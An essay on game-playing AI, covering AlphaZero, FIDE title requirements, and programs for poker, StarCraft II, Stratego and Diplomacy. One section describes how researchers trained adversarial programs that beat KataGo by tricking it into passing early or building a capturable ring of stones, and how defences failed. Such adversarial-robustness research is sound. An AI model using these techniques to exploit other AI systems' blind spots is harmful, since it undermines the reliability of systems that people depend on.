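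The general part of AlphaZero is its method, which combines a network, search and self-play. To move from one game to another, the team changed only the amount of exploration and the schedule for adjusting the network. Chess was a real test of the method because DeepMind had developed it for Go, whose rules suit the type of network in AlphaZero. The rules of Go are the same all over the board and mostly concern neighbouring points. In chess, pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in a single turn. In 2018, Silver and colleagues described their result as a step toward a program that could learn to master any game.

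Each trained network can play only its own game because its inputs and outputs are specific to that game. The chess network takes 119 8-by-8 grids as input and gives probabilities for 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network takes 17 19-by-19 grids and gives probabilities for 362. The chess network therefore cannot receive a Go position as input. When DeepMind later adapted the approach to mathematics, it had to train a new system.

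### How a weak player beat KataGo

A program's rating comes from games against ordinary opponents, so it is a poor guide to how the program will do against an opponent trained only to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent to play KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

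Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's parameters, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to get the network's top-rated move, and it used these moves in its own search. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

An early adversary won by leading KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which won by inducing KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

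Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human player, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. More search probably fails to solve the problem because the network misjudges many of these positions in the same direction, so averaging its evaluations doesn't cancel the errors.

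The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because they give each player a single number. If the adversary's rating came only from its games against KataGo, it would rank as the best Go player in the world.

People can use the plan too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and an amateur player, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others in the computer Go community have since used the plan to beat KataGo and several other strong programs.

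KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was at fault. New adversaries beat all three.

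| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
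| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and attacks on defended programs generally needed more computing per win. The adversary in the December 2023 row used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. All the others in the table used some version of the ring. These versions look much alike to a human player, and beginners can easily learn to defend against them, but training KataGo on one version did not protect it from the next.

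Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself meets the positions it tends to create, and may never need a correct rule for judging rings. If so, the millions of practice games were less varied than one might expect from so many.

A rare weakness arguably does not undo KataGo's overall strength. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. KataGo still beats the best people in ordinary games, and a rating is supposed to measure average results. Human players also have blind spots, but nobody can copy a champion and play against the copy until a flaw turns up.

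The reply is right about strength, and KataGo's losses give no reason to doubt that machines play Go better than people. But the losses are evidence against the common inference that a program stronger than a professional must understand everything about the game that a professional does. KataGo lacked a piece of knowledge that amateurs pick up easily. Its network also doesn't change between games, so the same plan can beat it again the next day, whereas a person who lost a large ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game.

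## What does a chess title require beyond playing well?

Even a program with no weakness like KataGo's would do only part of what a grandmaster does. Grandmasters choose moves, but they also enter tournaments, travel to them, sit at the board for hours and go back the next month, usually for years before they get the title. This difference gives rise to an argument against reading much into victories at chess:

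1. A player earns a chess title in the world, through results at recognised events.
2. Getting those results takes many abilities besides choosing moves, such as planning a trip, paying a fee and dealing with officials.
3. A chess engine has none of these other abilities.
4. So "AI has mastered chess" is true only of the part that consists of choosing moves.

Few people would deny the conclusion, since Stockfish plainly does nothing but choose moves. The argument matters because the abilities an engine lacks may be the ordinary ones a general AI would need. If so, playing well is weaker evidence of progress toward general AI than doing the other things a title requires. But the rules for titles show why the second premise is weaker than it looks.

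### How a player becomes a grandmaster

FIDE awards the grandmaster title, the highest in chess, for life. Under the rules that FIDE (2023) approved for use from January 2024, a player must have reached a rating of 2500 at some point and earned norms covering at least 27 games. A norm is a tournament performance that counts toward a title. Most norms cover nine games, so players usually need three.

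To earn a norm, a player has to perform like someone rated 2600. FIDE calculates this performance by taking the opponents' average rating and adding or subtracting a number that depends on the player's score. Suppose the opponents average 2380, the lowest average FIDE allows. If the player scores seven points from nine games, or 78%, FIDE's table adds 220, which makes exactly 2600. Against opponents who average 2600, four and a half points are enough. A player rated 2500 therefore has to do better than usual three times. McShane (2023), in *Norm score*, writes that countless players have needed just one more good game and then wilted under the pressure.

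The player's opponents also have to meet certain requirements. At least half must hold titles, and at least a third must be grandmasters, with a minimum of three. No more than three-fifths may come from the player's own national federation, and the field must normally include players from at least two others. A player who lives in a country with few grandmasters will probably have to compete abroad. One norm must come from a large open tournament, a national championship final or another event on a short list, so a player can't earn all three in small tournaments set up for the purpose.

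A title also requires paperwork. The organiser registers the tournament with FIDE, normally at least 30 days ahead. A licensed arbiter supervises the games and signs a certificate for each norm. The player's federation sends FIDE the application and pays the fee, and FIDE posts the details online for at least 30 days so that people can object. A few players don't need norms. Under FIDE's *Table for Direct Titles effective from 1 January 2026*, the world under-18 champion and anyone who reaches the last 16 of the World Cup get the title directly, although such a player must still have reached a rating of 2300.

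In Lichess' *How To Become A Grandmaster In Chess*, the Swiss grandmaster Noël Studer recalls first touching a chess piece in about 2006 and earning the title in 2017, with barely a week off from chess in between. FIDE introduced the title in 1950, and by 2022 just over 2,000 people had earned it, while FIDE's database held 367,398 players. FIDE (2025) approved three new grandmasters at a meeting in December 2025.

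An engine would find the chess itself easy. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, gives an estimated rating of 3642 for the best engine, 760 points above the highest that any person has reached and more than 1,000 above the standard for a norm. The other tasks look like this:

| Task | A person seeking the title | Machines that played in human events |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing moves | The player | The machine |
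| Moving pieces, pressing the clock, writing down moves | The player | A human operator |
| Offering a draw or resigning | The player | The operator, in some cases on the machine's instruction |
| Choosing events | The player, often with a coach or parents | The machine's owners, from the few events open to it |
| Entering and paying | The player or a helper | The owners |
| Getting there | The player | The owners transport the machine |
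| Dealing with arbiters | The player | The operator |
| Getting better over the years | The player, by study and practice | The builders, by changing the program and hardware |
| Applying for the title | The player's federation | Nobody |

When Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1997, members of its team took turns sitting opposite him to type in his moves and play the machine's moves on the board, while IBM arranged everything else.

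The middle column matters as much as the right-hand one, because even people do not have to do everything in it themselves. Abhimanyu Mishra, the youngest grandmaster when Studer wrote, got the title at the age of 12 years and four months, and someone else presumably arranged his travel. Players also do not need to be able to move the pieces. US Chess, the American federation, lets a blind or disabled player have an assistant who makes the moves on the opponent's board, starts the clock, keeps score and calls the tournament director (US Chess, 2020). These are close to the jobs that the same rulebook gives a computer's operator. US Chess asks only that players can communicate their chosen moves clearly and without prompting.

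Chess officials already let a helper do most of the extra tasks. The second premise is true only if it means that somebody must do them, not that the player must. The player must still choose the moves and have whatever stamina and nerve it takes to keep choosing well.

### Belle, Deep Thought and the federations

Machines have competed in human chess tournaments. One was Belle, which Ken Thompson, the creator of the Unix operating system, built with Joe Condon at Bell Labs. It won the world computer championship in 1980. In 1983, according to Hsu and colleagues, its rating passed 2200, the US threshold for a national master. Regan records that it scored 5½ out of 10 at that year's US Open. Dana Mackenzie, who played for a Princeton team, remembers beating it when it played third board for a Bell Labs team.

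Belle had more trouble with travel. In 1982 the Soviet Chess Federation and the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik invited Thompson to show the machine in Moscow. Thompson checked it in as freight at Kennedy airport in New York and flew out, but Belle never arrived, and the hosts cancelled the lectures. Friedel (2020), who was also a guest in Moscow, writes in *Ken Thompson* that Botvinnik climbed into the plane's hold to make sure it wasn't there. US officials had confiscated the machine because the law forbade exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department thought that Belle might be of military use, according to a *Washington Post* report copied to Usenet by G:asa (1982) in *Can You Top This?*. Thompson told the newspaper that it might kill a few people if someone threw it out of a plane.

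This story shows little about Belle's abilities, because Belle was Thompson's luggage and never tried to travel by itself. Customs officers can also turn back a person, but a person can ask what is wrong, telephone somebody or take a later flight. Belle depended on Thompson and Condon for all of that.

Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, came closest to a grandmaster's performance while machines still played in ordinary tournaments. At Long Beach, California, in November 1988, it won six games, drew one and lost one, tying for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles. It beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. Miles received the whole $10,000 first prize because machines could not win money. By 1990 Deep Thought had a US rating of 2552, and its results since August 1988 corresponded to a rating above 2600. Both figures exceed those FIDE sets for a grandmaster,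 although they are on the American scale. But it had played only 24 tournament-standard games against grandmasters and international masters, the next rank down. Regan notes that human opponents were scarce and that a major version of a machine rarely got more than a dozen serious games against them. A machine of that time would have struggled to find 27 suitable games even if FIDE had been willing to count them.

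The federations let computers compete, but under different rules from human players. Under the 2020 American rules, the owner of an experimental program could register it as a member of US Chess for the usual dues, and the program could then earn a rating. The organiser had to agree to the program's entry and advertise its participation in advance, and the program could win only prizes reserved for computers. During play, the operator could not change any setting that might affect the game, but could resign or agree to a draw without consulting the program. FIDE's *Playing Rules for Computers*, which include amendments from 1993, call the operator "the computer's player" and also allow computers to win only special prizes.

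FIDE also protected its titles. Its title rules, as amended in 2012, did not let players count games against computers toward a norm. Its 2024 rules do not mention computers, but they exclude games against opponents who belong to no FIDE federation. US Chess deleted its section on computer participants in 2024, according to the list of changes in US Chess' *Official Rules of Chess* (2025). By then few people probably wanted to be paired with a computer, since a program on a mobile phone had scored 9½ out of 10 in a South American tournament in 2009.

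US Chess also punished players who consulted a computer as if they had asked another person for advice. Whether someone who played an engine's moves at the board was cheating or operating the machine therefore depended on whose name the result was recorded under. The Turk, an 18th-century chess automaton, had a human chess master hidden inside its mechanical body. Deep Thought and Deep Blue reversed this arrangement, since the machine chose the moves and a person made them on the board.

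### What would a fair contest be?

People often object that matches between a person and a machine are unfair, and the title argument is in part that objection, since the machine gets so much help. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) breaks fairness down into seven questions about whether the two sides receive the same information, can act in the same ways, have had the same amount of practice, can draw on the same recorded knowledge (such as libraries of openings), have equal computing power, are equally affected by fear and tiredness, and know the same things about the world outside the game.

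How much each question matters depends on the game. In the strategy video game StarCraft II, information and action matter a lot. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals in private when it could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from both players. DeepMind then made it move its view around the map as a person must, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. One game is not enough to establish that the change caused the defeat, but the restriction was relevant to the skill the match was meant to test.

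In a board game, how a player sees the board and moves the pieces hardly matters. AlphaGo needed a person to enter Lee Sedol's moves and place its stones. Canaan and colleagues argue that adding a camera and a robot arm would have been an interesting engineering project, but wouldn't have made AlphaGo a better Go player or the match fairer. The same applies to chess. Human players and engines differ much more in other ways. A person would need thousands of years to get as much practice as AlphaZero had, and engines don't get nervous in the last round as people can.

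That last difference complicates the title argument, because some of what makes a title hard for people is no trouble for a machine. McShane's players faltered one game short of a norm, and Studer needed more than ten years of steady motivation. An engine plays its ninth game as well as its first. If we count hotel booking against the machine, we should also count its lack of nerves in its favour, or accept that titles measure a mixture of things that suits neither side.

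Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human being, with a human history. They infer that success at any single game cannot establish human-level intelligence. This seems right, but it does not help anyone who wants to use titles as a better test. A machine that had to earn a title exactly as a person does would have to be almost a person. A system could fail that test and still run a business, write software and manage a hospital's supplies, which is the kind of breadth people usually mean by general AI. Canaan and colleagues also point out that an advantage that seems unfair in a game, such as taking in more information than a person could, may be desirable elsewhere.

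### Are the missing abilities important?

Machines have no chess titles partly because federations never offered them any. The rules also kept Deep Thought from receiving the Long Beach prize, so its lack of prize money is no evidence about its abilities. But the rules don't explain everything. For years a program could enter American tournaments and earn a rating, but the rules provided for an operator because programs needed people to fill in the form and move the pieces. Nobody seems to have tried to build a chess machine that could do without an operator. The builders wanted to know whether their machine could beat Kasparov, and teaching it to reserve a hotel room would not have helped. The machines of that period were never tested on the rest of a grandmaster's work, though they would clearly have failed.

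A stronger reply is that playing well is the rare part of earning a title. Most adults can book a train and find a tournament hall, but only a couple of thousand people have ever become grandmasters. Employers and journalists who admire grandmasters admire them for their chess, so a machine that plays better than any grandmaster has surely done the impressive part.

This is a convincing answer to the complaint that machines have not mastered chess. People accept that pocket calculators have mastered division, even though calculators cannot get to an exam on their own. A chess title can distinguish between people only by something that differs between them. Nearly all serious candidates can get to a tournament, so a title shows almost nothing about who is best at getting there.

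The title argument is a much weaker answer to the question about general AI. An ability that nearly everyone has is useless for ranking people, but it may still be hard for machines, a point known as Moravec's paradox. An observer can assume that a human grandmaster has many ordinary abilities that the title does not test, such as reading a letter, apologising for being late and working out what to do when the hotel has lost a booking. The observer cannot assume that an engine has any of them. The title argument is therefore best understood as a point about inference. We can infer nothing about a program's everyday abilities from its playing at 2600 strength, and even for a person, that rating adds little to what we already assume.

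### Adding the other abilities

One might supply the missing abilities by combining a chess engine with other systems. Stockfish would choose the moves, a robot arm would play them, and a general-purpose model would write the emails, buy the tickets and talk to the arbiter. This was unrealistic in 1997, but by late 2026 engineers could at least make a serious attempt. Its success would depend on how reliably each part worked and what happened when one failed.

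An error rate that looks small in a test of single tasks can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose that getting to a tournament and completing it takes 40 steps besides choosing moves, such as checking that the event can produce a norm, registering before the deadline, paying, arranging a visa, finding the hall and signing the score sheet. Suppose also that every step has to work and that the steps succeed or fail independently. If each step works 95% of the time, the chance that all 40 do is 0.95^40, or about 13%. At 99% a step, it is 0.99^40, or about 67%. For even odds of success, each step would have to be about 98.3% reliable.

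This calculation leaves out the main thing competent people do, which is to notice when something has gone wrong and fix it. If the system still makes an error at 5% of the steps but repairs four errors out of five, only 1% of the steps end in failure, and the chance of completing all 40 rises from 13% to 67%. Making only a fifth as many errors would have the same effect. If the system repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance rises to 82%.

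Friedel's trip to Moscow is a good example, because finding Thompson there took a visit to a bookshop that no list of 40 steps drawn up in advance would have included. The two planned to stay at the same hotel. If Thompson had to move, he was to leave his new address there, and failing that they would meet in Red Square at ten the next morning. Friedel couldn't find Thompson at the hotel, where the staff had never heard of him. The next morning Friedel's guide refused to take him to Red Square, because a huge crowd was gathering there to mark the end of the Second World War. Friedel wanted to phone Botvinnik instead. The guide would not call such an eminent man without knowing his patronymic, the part of a Russian name that comes from the father's, and went to a bookshop to look it up. The call got through, and Friedel found Thompson.

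Assuming that errors are independent can also mislead, because failures often come in clusters, for example when a system cannot read a certain website at all. For a given average reliability, clustering makes a perfect run more likely. In the extreme case, a system that gets everything right on 95% of trips and everything wrong on the rest has a 95% chance of a perfect trip, not the 13% implied by independence. Some errors are also more serious than others. If an application for a title reaches FIDE too late for one meeting, FIDE considers it at the next, but a player who misses the last flight may miss the tournament.

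FIDE sets no limit on how many times a player can try for a norm. Suppose the engine earned one every time the rest of the system got it through a tournament. With a 13% chance of getting through, it would need about 23 trips on average to collect three norms, and with a 67% chance, between four and five. Making 23 trips would be an absurd waste of money, but the system would still get the required norms. Unlike a rescue, which must succeed the first time, a title allows for repeated failure, so earning one would not prove that the system was reliable.

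The clerical work is probably now the easier half. Current AI agents can use a web browser and keep notes over a long task. According to Anthropic's figures from November 2026, the best of them matches a human professional on about two-fifths of a set of paid freelance projects. Those projects differ from booking travel, but many are harder. A tournament entry is a short form, and the dates and fees are public. The hard part would be handling exceptions, such as an organiser replying in Serbian that the playing hall has moved.

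Progress in handling objects has been slower. Anicker wrote in 2025 that machines no grandmaster could hope to beat still struggled with door handles. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and the task was repetitive and the setting familiar. If a robot handled chess pieces with the same reliability, it would complete about one 40-move game in five without a slip. But most slips at the board are harmless, since a player can set a fallen bishop upright. An arm built only for chess would also have an easier job than a robot in a car factory.

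The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid through ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This result is more interesting for the title argument than the car-parts robot, even though the score is lower and the humanoid was simulated. The car-parts robot shows that a machine can do one physical job well, but a language model that can control a body can also write to an organiser or read the tournament rules, so one model might cover several rows of the table.

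If a system of this kind did earn its norms, that would be stronger evidence of general ability than anything Deep Blue did. Almost none of that evidence would come from the chess engine, since one could replace Stockfish with a bridge program and use nearly all the rest of the system at a bridge tournament the following week.

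## Is hidden information the barrier?

Sceptics often say machines win at chess and Go because both players can see the whole board. If so, machines should fail when some of the facts are hidden. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, considered hidden facts essential. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a poker program, quotes him as saying, "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception."

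Hidden information still looked like a plausible barrier in early 2018. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), programs could by then win at two-player poker, but the best people still beat them at the video game StarCraft II, which hides most of the map. Noam Brown, a doctoral student who had helped build the winning poker program, complained that most AI researchers were neglecting hidden information. Researchers have since tried a series of games that have it.

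### Why ordinary search fails

Hidden information causes trouble even in a game as short as rock-paper-scissors. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which the winner takes one point from the loser, or two if either player chose scissors.

The balanced strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every move earns nothing on average. Rock gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points from scissors and loses 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to paper. Paper gains 0.4 from rock and loses 0.4 to scissors. Scissors gains 0.8 from paper and loses 0.8 to rock.

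If a program searches one step ahead, as a chess program would, and looks up what each move is worth when both sides play well, it gets zero for rock, paper and scissors alike. It can't work out the 40, 40 and 20 split from those values. It might as well always choose rock, and then an opponent who notices will always choose paper.

A strong chess move is still strong when the opponent expects it, but in rock-paper-scissors the value of a move depends on how often the player chooses it. The same is true of bluffing at poker. Opponents fold when a player who never bluffs makes a bet, so that player's good hands earn little, and they call a player who bluffs all the time. A program therefore has to work out the probabilities of its different plays together.

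The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often is guaranteed to at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The most popular method for finding an equilibrium in games with hidden information is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. The program plays both sides and repeats four steps:

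1. It calculates what each possible move would have earned, on average, against the opponent's current strategy.
2. It subtracts what its own strategy earned. The difference is its regret for not having played that move.
3. It adds this regret to a running total for the move.
4. In the next round, it plays each move in proportion to its total regret. A move with a negative total gets no share.

The table applies this to the game with doubled stakes. Both copies of the program start by playing each move a third of the time. Their strategies always match, so each earns zero on average, and the regret for a move is what that move would have earned. The numbers in each cell are for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

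| Round | Strategy | What each move would have earned | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +1/3, −1/3, 0 | +1/3, −1/3, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, +1, −2 | +1/3, +2/3, −2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −2/3, +1/3, +2/3 | −1/3, +1, −4/3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, +2 | −4/3, +1, +2/3 |

After round 1, only rock has a positive total, so both copies play rock in round 2. Paper would have beaten it, so paper gets two-thirds of the play in round 3. The strategy for a single round keeps shifting, but the average over all rounds stabilizes. It is 42% rock, 50% paper and 8% scissors after four rounds, and approaches 40%, 40% and 20% with many more.

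A poker program keeps separate totals for each situation a player can distinguish by their own cards and the betting so far. It weights each change to a total by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would produce the situation if the player did everything possible to reach it. This weighting is called "counterfactual" because of that hypothetical. If the probability is 10%, and calling a bet would have earned five chips more than the current strategy did, the total for calling goes up by 0.5.

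If betting with a bad hand would have made money, the regret value for that bet rises and the program makes it more often, so it learns to bluff without separate instructions.

### Searching over beliefs

Basic counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) goes through the whole game, but two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the standard test for poker programs, has about 10^164 possible states, according to Physics Today. A poker program can't stop its search early and score the cards and chips alone, as a chess program scores the board, because the value of a situation also depends on what each player believes about the other's cards.

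ReBeL, a program built by Brown and colleagues at Facebook, makes those beliefs part of the position. They explain the idea with a card game. Each player receives one of 52 cards, but only a referee may look at them. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee chooses the player's action using the probabilities for their actual card. Everyone hears the announcements, so they can all update their beliefs in the same way.

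Suppose a player is equally likely to hold an ace or a two, and announces that they would always raise with the ace and a quarter of the time with the two. If the referee then raises, the chance of an ace becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. Everyone knows the probability that each player holds each of the 52 cards, 104 probabilities in all, and the rest of the position is public. This makes it a game of perfect information, with the same best strategies as before.

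ReBeL learns by self-play to estimate the value of such positions and uses CFR to search a few steps ahead from them. In a game like chess, which has no hidden information, the method becomes similar to AlphaZero's.

Real opponents do not announce their strategies, so the program has to estimate them, and a small error can lead to large losses. Consider a version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors beating paper is worth two points. If the program estimated that its opponent played 41% rock, 40% paper and 19% scissors, its best reply would be paper every time, for an expected gain of 0.03 points. An opponent who worked this out would play scissors and win two points. ReBeL avoids this by stopping CFR after a randomly chosen round and using the strategy from that round, which may be lopsided on one occasion but is balanced on average.

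DeepMind's *Student of Games* (2021) used a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive they usually can't see. By then, games with hidden information no longer required a separate kind of program.

### Poker

Libratus, a program by Brown and his adviser Tuomas Sandholm, played four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017. After 20 days and 120,000 hands, it was $1.7 million ahead. That is an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.039 big blinds, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

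Results against one person are much less certain. Libratus beat Dong Kim, who did best of the four, by 29 thousandths, with a standard deviation of 78. ReBeL later played Kim for 7,500 hands and won by 165 thousandths, with a standard deviation of 69.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, played six-player poker. An equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees breaking even when there are more than two players, because two opponents can hurt a third without intending to. Pluribus still won about 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against changing groups of five professionals. When it searched ahead, it considered several prepared strategies that each player might use for the rest of the hand.

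The same year, *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games* (Matheson, 2019) described an MIT program for games in which players don't know who is on their side. The program had to infer other players' loyalties from their actions.

### StarCraft II and the argument about speed

In StarCraft II, players build armies and fight on a map that shows only the areas near their own soldiers and buildings. A game can involve thousands of moves. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned from records of human games and then trained against a league of other versions of itself, some of which were trained only to find its weaknesses. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each.

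Some players objected that AlphaStar did not have to move its view around the map as people do, and others objected to its speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than a professional. Critics replied that during battles it still gave accurate orders in bursts faster than a human hand could, and that many of a professional's clicks have no effect. If AlphaStar won because of such bursts, its victories were poor evidence that it could plan under uncertainty.

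DeepMind addressed much of this in a *Nature* paper later in 2019. The new version used a movable view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It reached grandmaster level with each of the game's three armies and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server. However, DeepMind did not show that this restricted version could beat the best professionals.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays an online war game. Most of the argument about speed doesn't apply here because every player gets one move each half-second, although a program never misses its turn through slow clicking. Players see only their own land and the squares next to it. To win, they must find and capture the enemy's base.

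The program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It had no human games to copy, and its only reward was for winning or losing. It then played on the public server for two months and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the game's community regards as the best ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against another leading player.

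Straka and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that attention in one part of it was concentrated on the area where the enemy base probably was. Between the first contact with enemy forces and the discovery of the base, the point of greatest attention was at or next to the base's location 79% of the time, compared with 12% for random guesses. The program may therefore have learned to track the base's hidden location, although this correlation does not prove that it used the information to choose moves.

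### Stratego

In poker, a few cards stay hidden for a few minutes. In Stratego, a board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank usually stays secret until the piece meets an enemy piece. Each player can choose from more than 10^33 arrangements, and a game often lasts hundreds of moves. According to DeepMind (2022), the techniques that worked at poker did not carry over to Stratego because its games are so long.

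DeepMind's own program, DeepNash, learned by self-play and did no search during games. It won 97.1% of 800 games against other programs and 84% of its games against human experts, according to *Stratego Master*, and ranked third on Gravon, the main site for online play. Its paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), quotes Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, as expecting DeepNash to do very well at the world championship.

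A clearer result came in 2025, when *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a program that was called Ataraxos when *Nature* published the work in October 2026. In July 2025 the program played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. That 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. The program also won 39 games and lost two against leading players at the world championship, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026).

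Ataraxos has separate neural networks for arranging its pieces, moving them and predicting what the opponent's pieces are. According to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026), it generates a number of likely opponent arrangements and tries its possible moves in each before choosing one. If an opponent protects a certain piece for a dozen moves, the program may rate that piece as more likely to be valuable or treat the protection as a probable bluff. The program uses some popular bluffs less often than people do and takes some risks that experienced players avoid.

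The match against Niemeijer lasted three weeks, so he had time to study the program between games. He found no reliable way to beat it. This is only weak evidence that the program has no weakness like KataGo's, since people had missed KataGo's for years.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while repeating DeepNash's training would cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices. RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* reports that, with small changes, the same approach worked at other games, including Hanabi, in which players cooperate and can see everyone's cards except their own.

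### Diplomacy

In all these games a player's moves come from a fixed list. Diplomacy is different because most of the play is conversation. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and promise each other support, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them together.

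In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy and negotiated in ordinary English. A planning module predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's orders, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Meta called this human-level play. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* notes that the company did not say Cicero was better than the best human players.

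Cicero depended more on records of human games than the poker programs did, because a program that practises cooperation only with copies of itself can develop habits that make no sense to a human ally. Communication between partners has also kept programs from fully mastering bridge. A program beat world champions at bridge in 2022, but only in a version without the bidding, the stage where partners tell each other about their cards.

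### What was always present

The most direct test is chess with part of the board hidden. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built Obscuro, the first program to play it better than any person. So machines can succeed at a game even when they can't see everything.

Games with hidden information also do not always require specialised mathematics. A study that MIT News described in June 2026 found that a well-tuned general-purpose learning method matched or beat methods based on game theory, such as CFR, on standard test games. Researchers had long assumed that the game-theory methods would clearly do better in these games. Straka's program for Generals.io used a general-purpose method of this kind.

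Each success still had several things in common with chess.

| System | What players cannot see | Where the system practised | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, Pluribus | Other players' cards | Simulated hands | Money won |
| AlphaStar | Most of the map | The game's own software, after study of human games | Winning |
| DeepNash, Ataraxos | The ranks of enemy pieces | Simulated games | Winning |
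| Cicero | Rivals' orders and private talks | Simulated games and records of human games | Territory held |
| Straka's program | Enemy land, armies and base | Simulated games | Winning |

The rules were also fixed each time, as they were even for MuZero.

Hidden information in a game is also limited, because the rules define all the possibilities. A poker player doesn't know which two cards the opponent has but knows that they come from a pack of 52. Even Stratego's 10^33 arrangements all use the same 40 pieces. A program can assign probabilities to such possibilities. None of the victories tested whether a program can cope when the possibilities aren't defined in advance. A shopkeeper who wonders why sales have dropped, for example, has no complete list of explanations. The cause could be a rival's discount, a closed road, a rumour or something that has never happened to the shop before.

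### The sceptical claim without visibility

A sceptic can therefore drop the objection about hidden information and still have a better one. Machines surpass people once somebody has supplied fixed rules, a place to practise and a score, but much of the difficulty of ordinary work comes from not having them.

The objection that games are unusually well defined predates computers' victories at poker. Simon's term "well-structured", for problems with a fixed form and a definite test, dates from 1973 and fits poker about as well as chess. In 2018, a year after Libratus won at poker, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that "games are a very, very unusual thing". In the same article, Chelsea Finn, who was then training robot arms at Berkeley, said that all the famous results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly.

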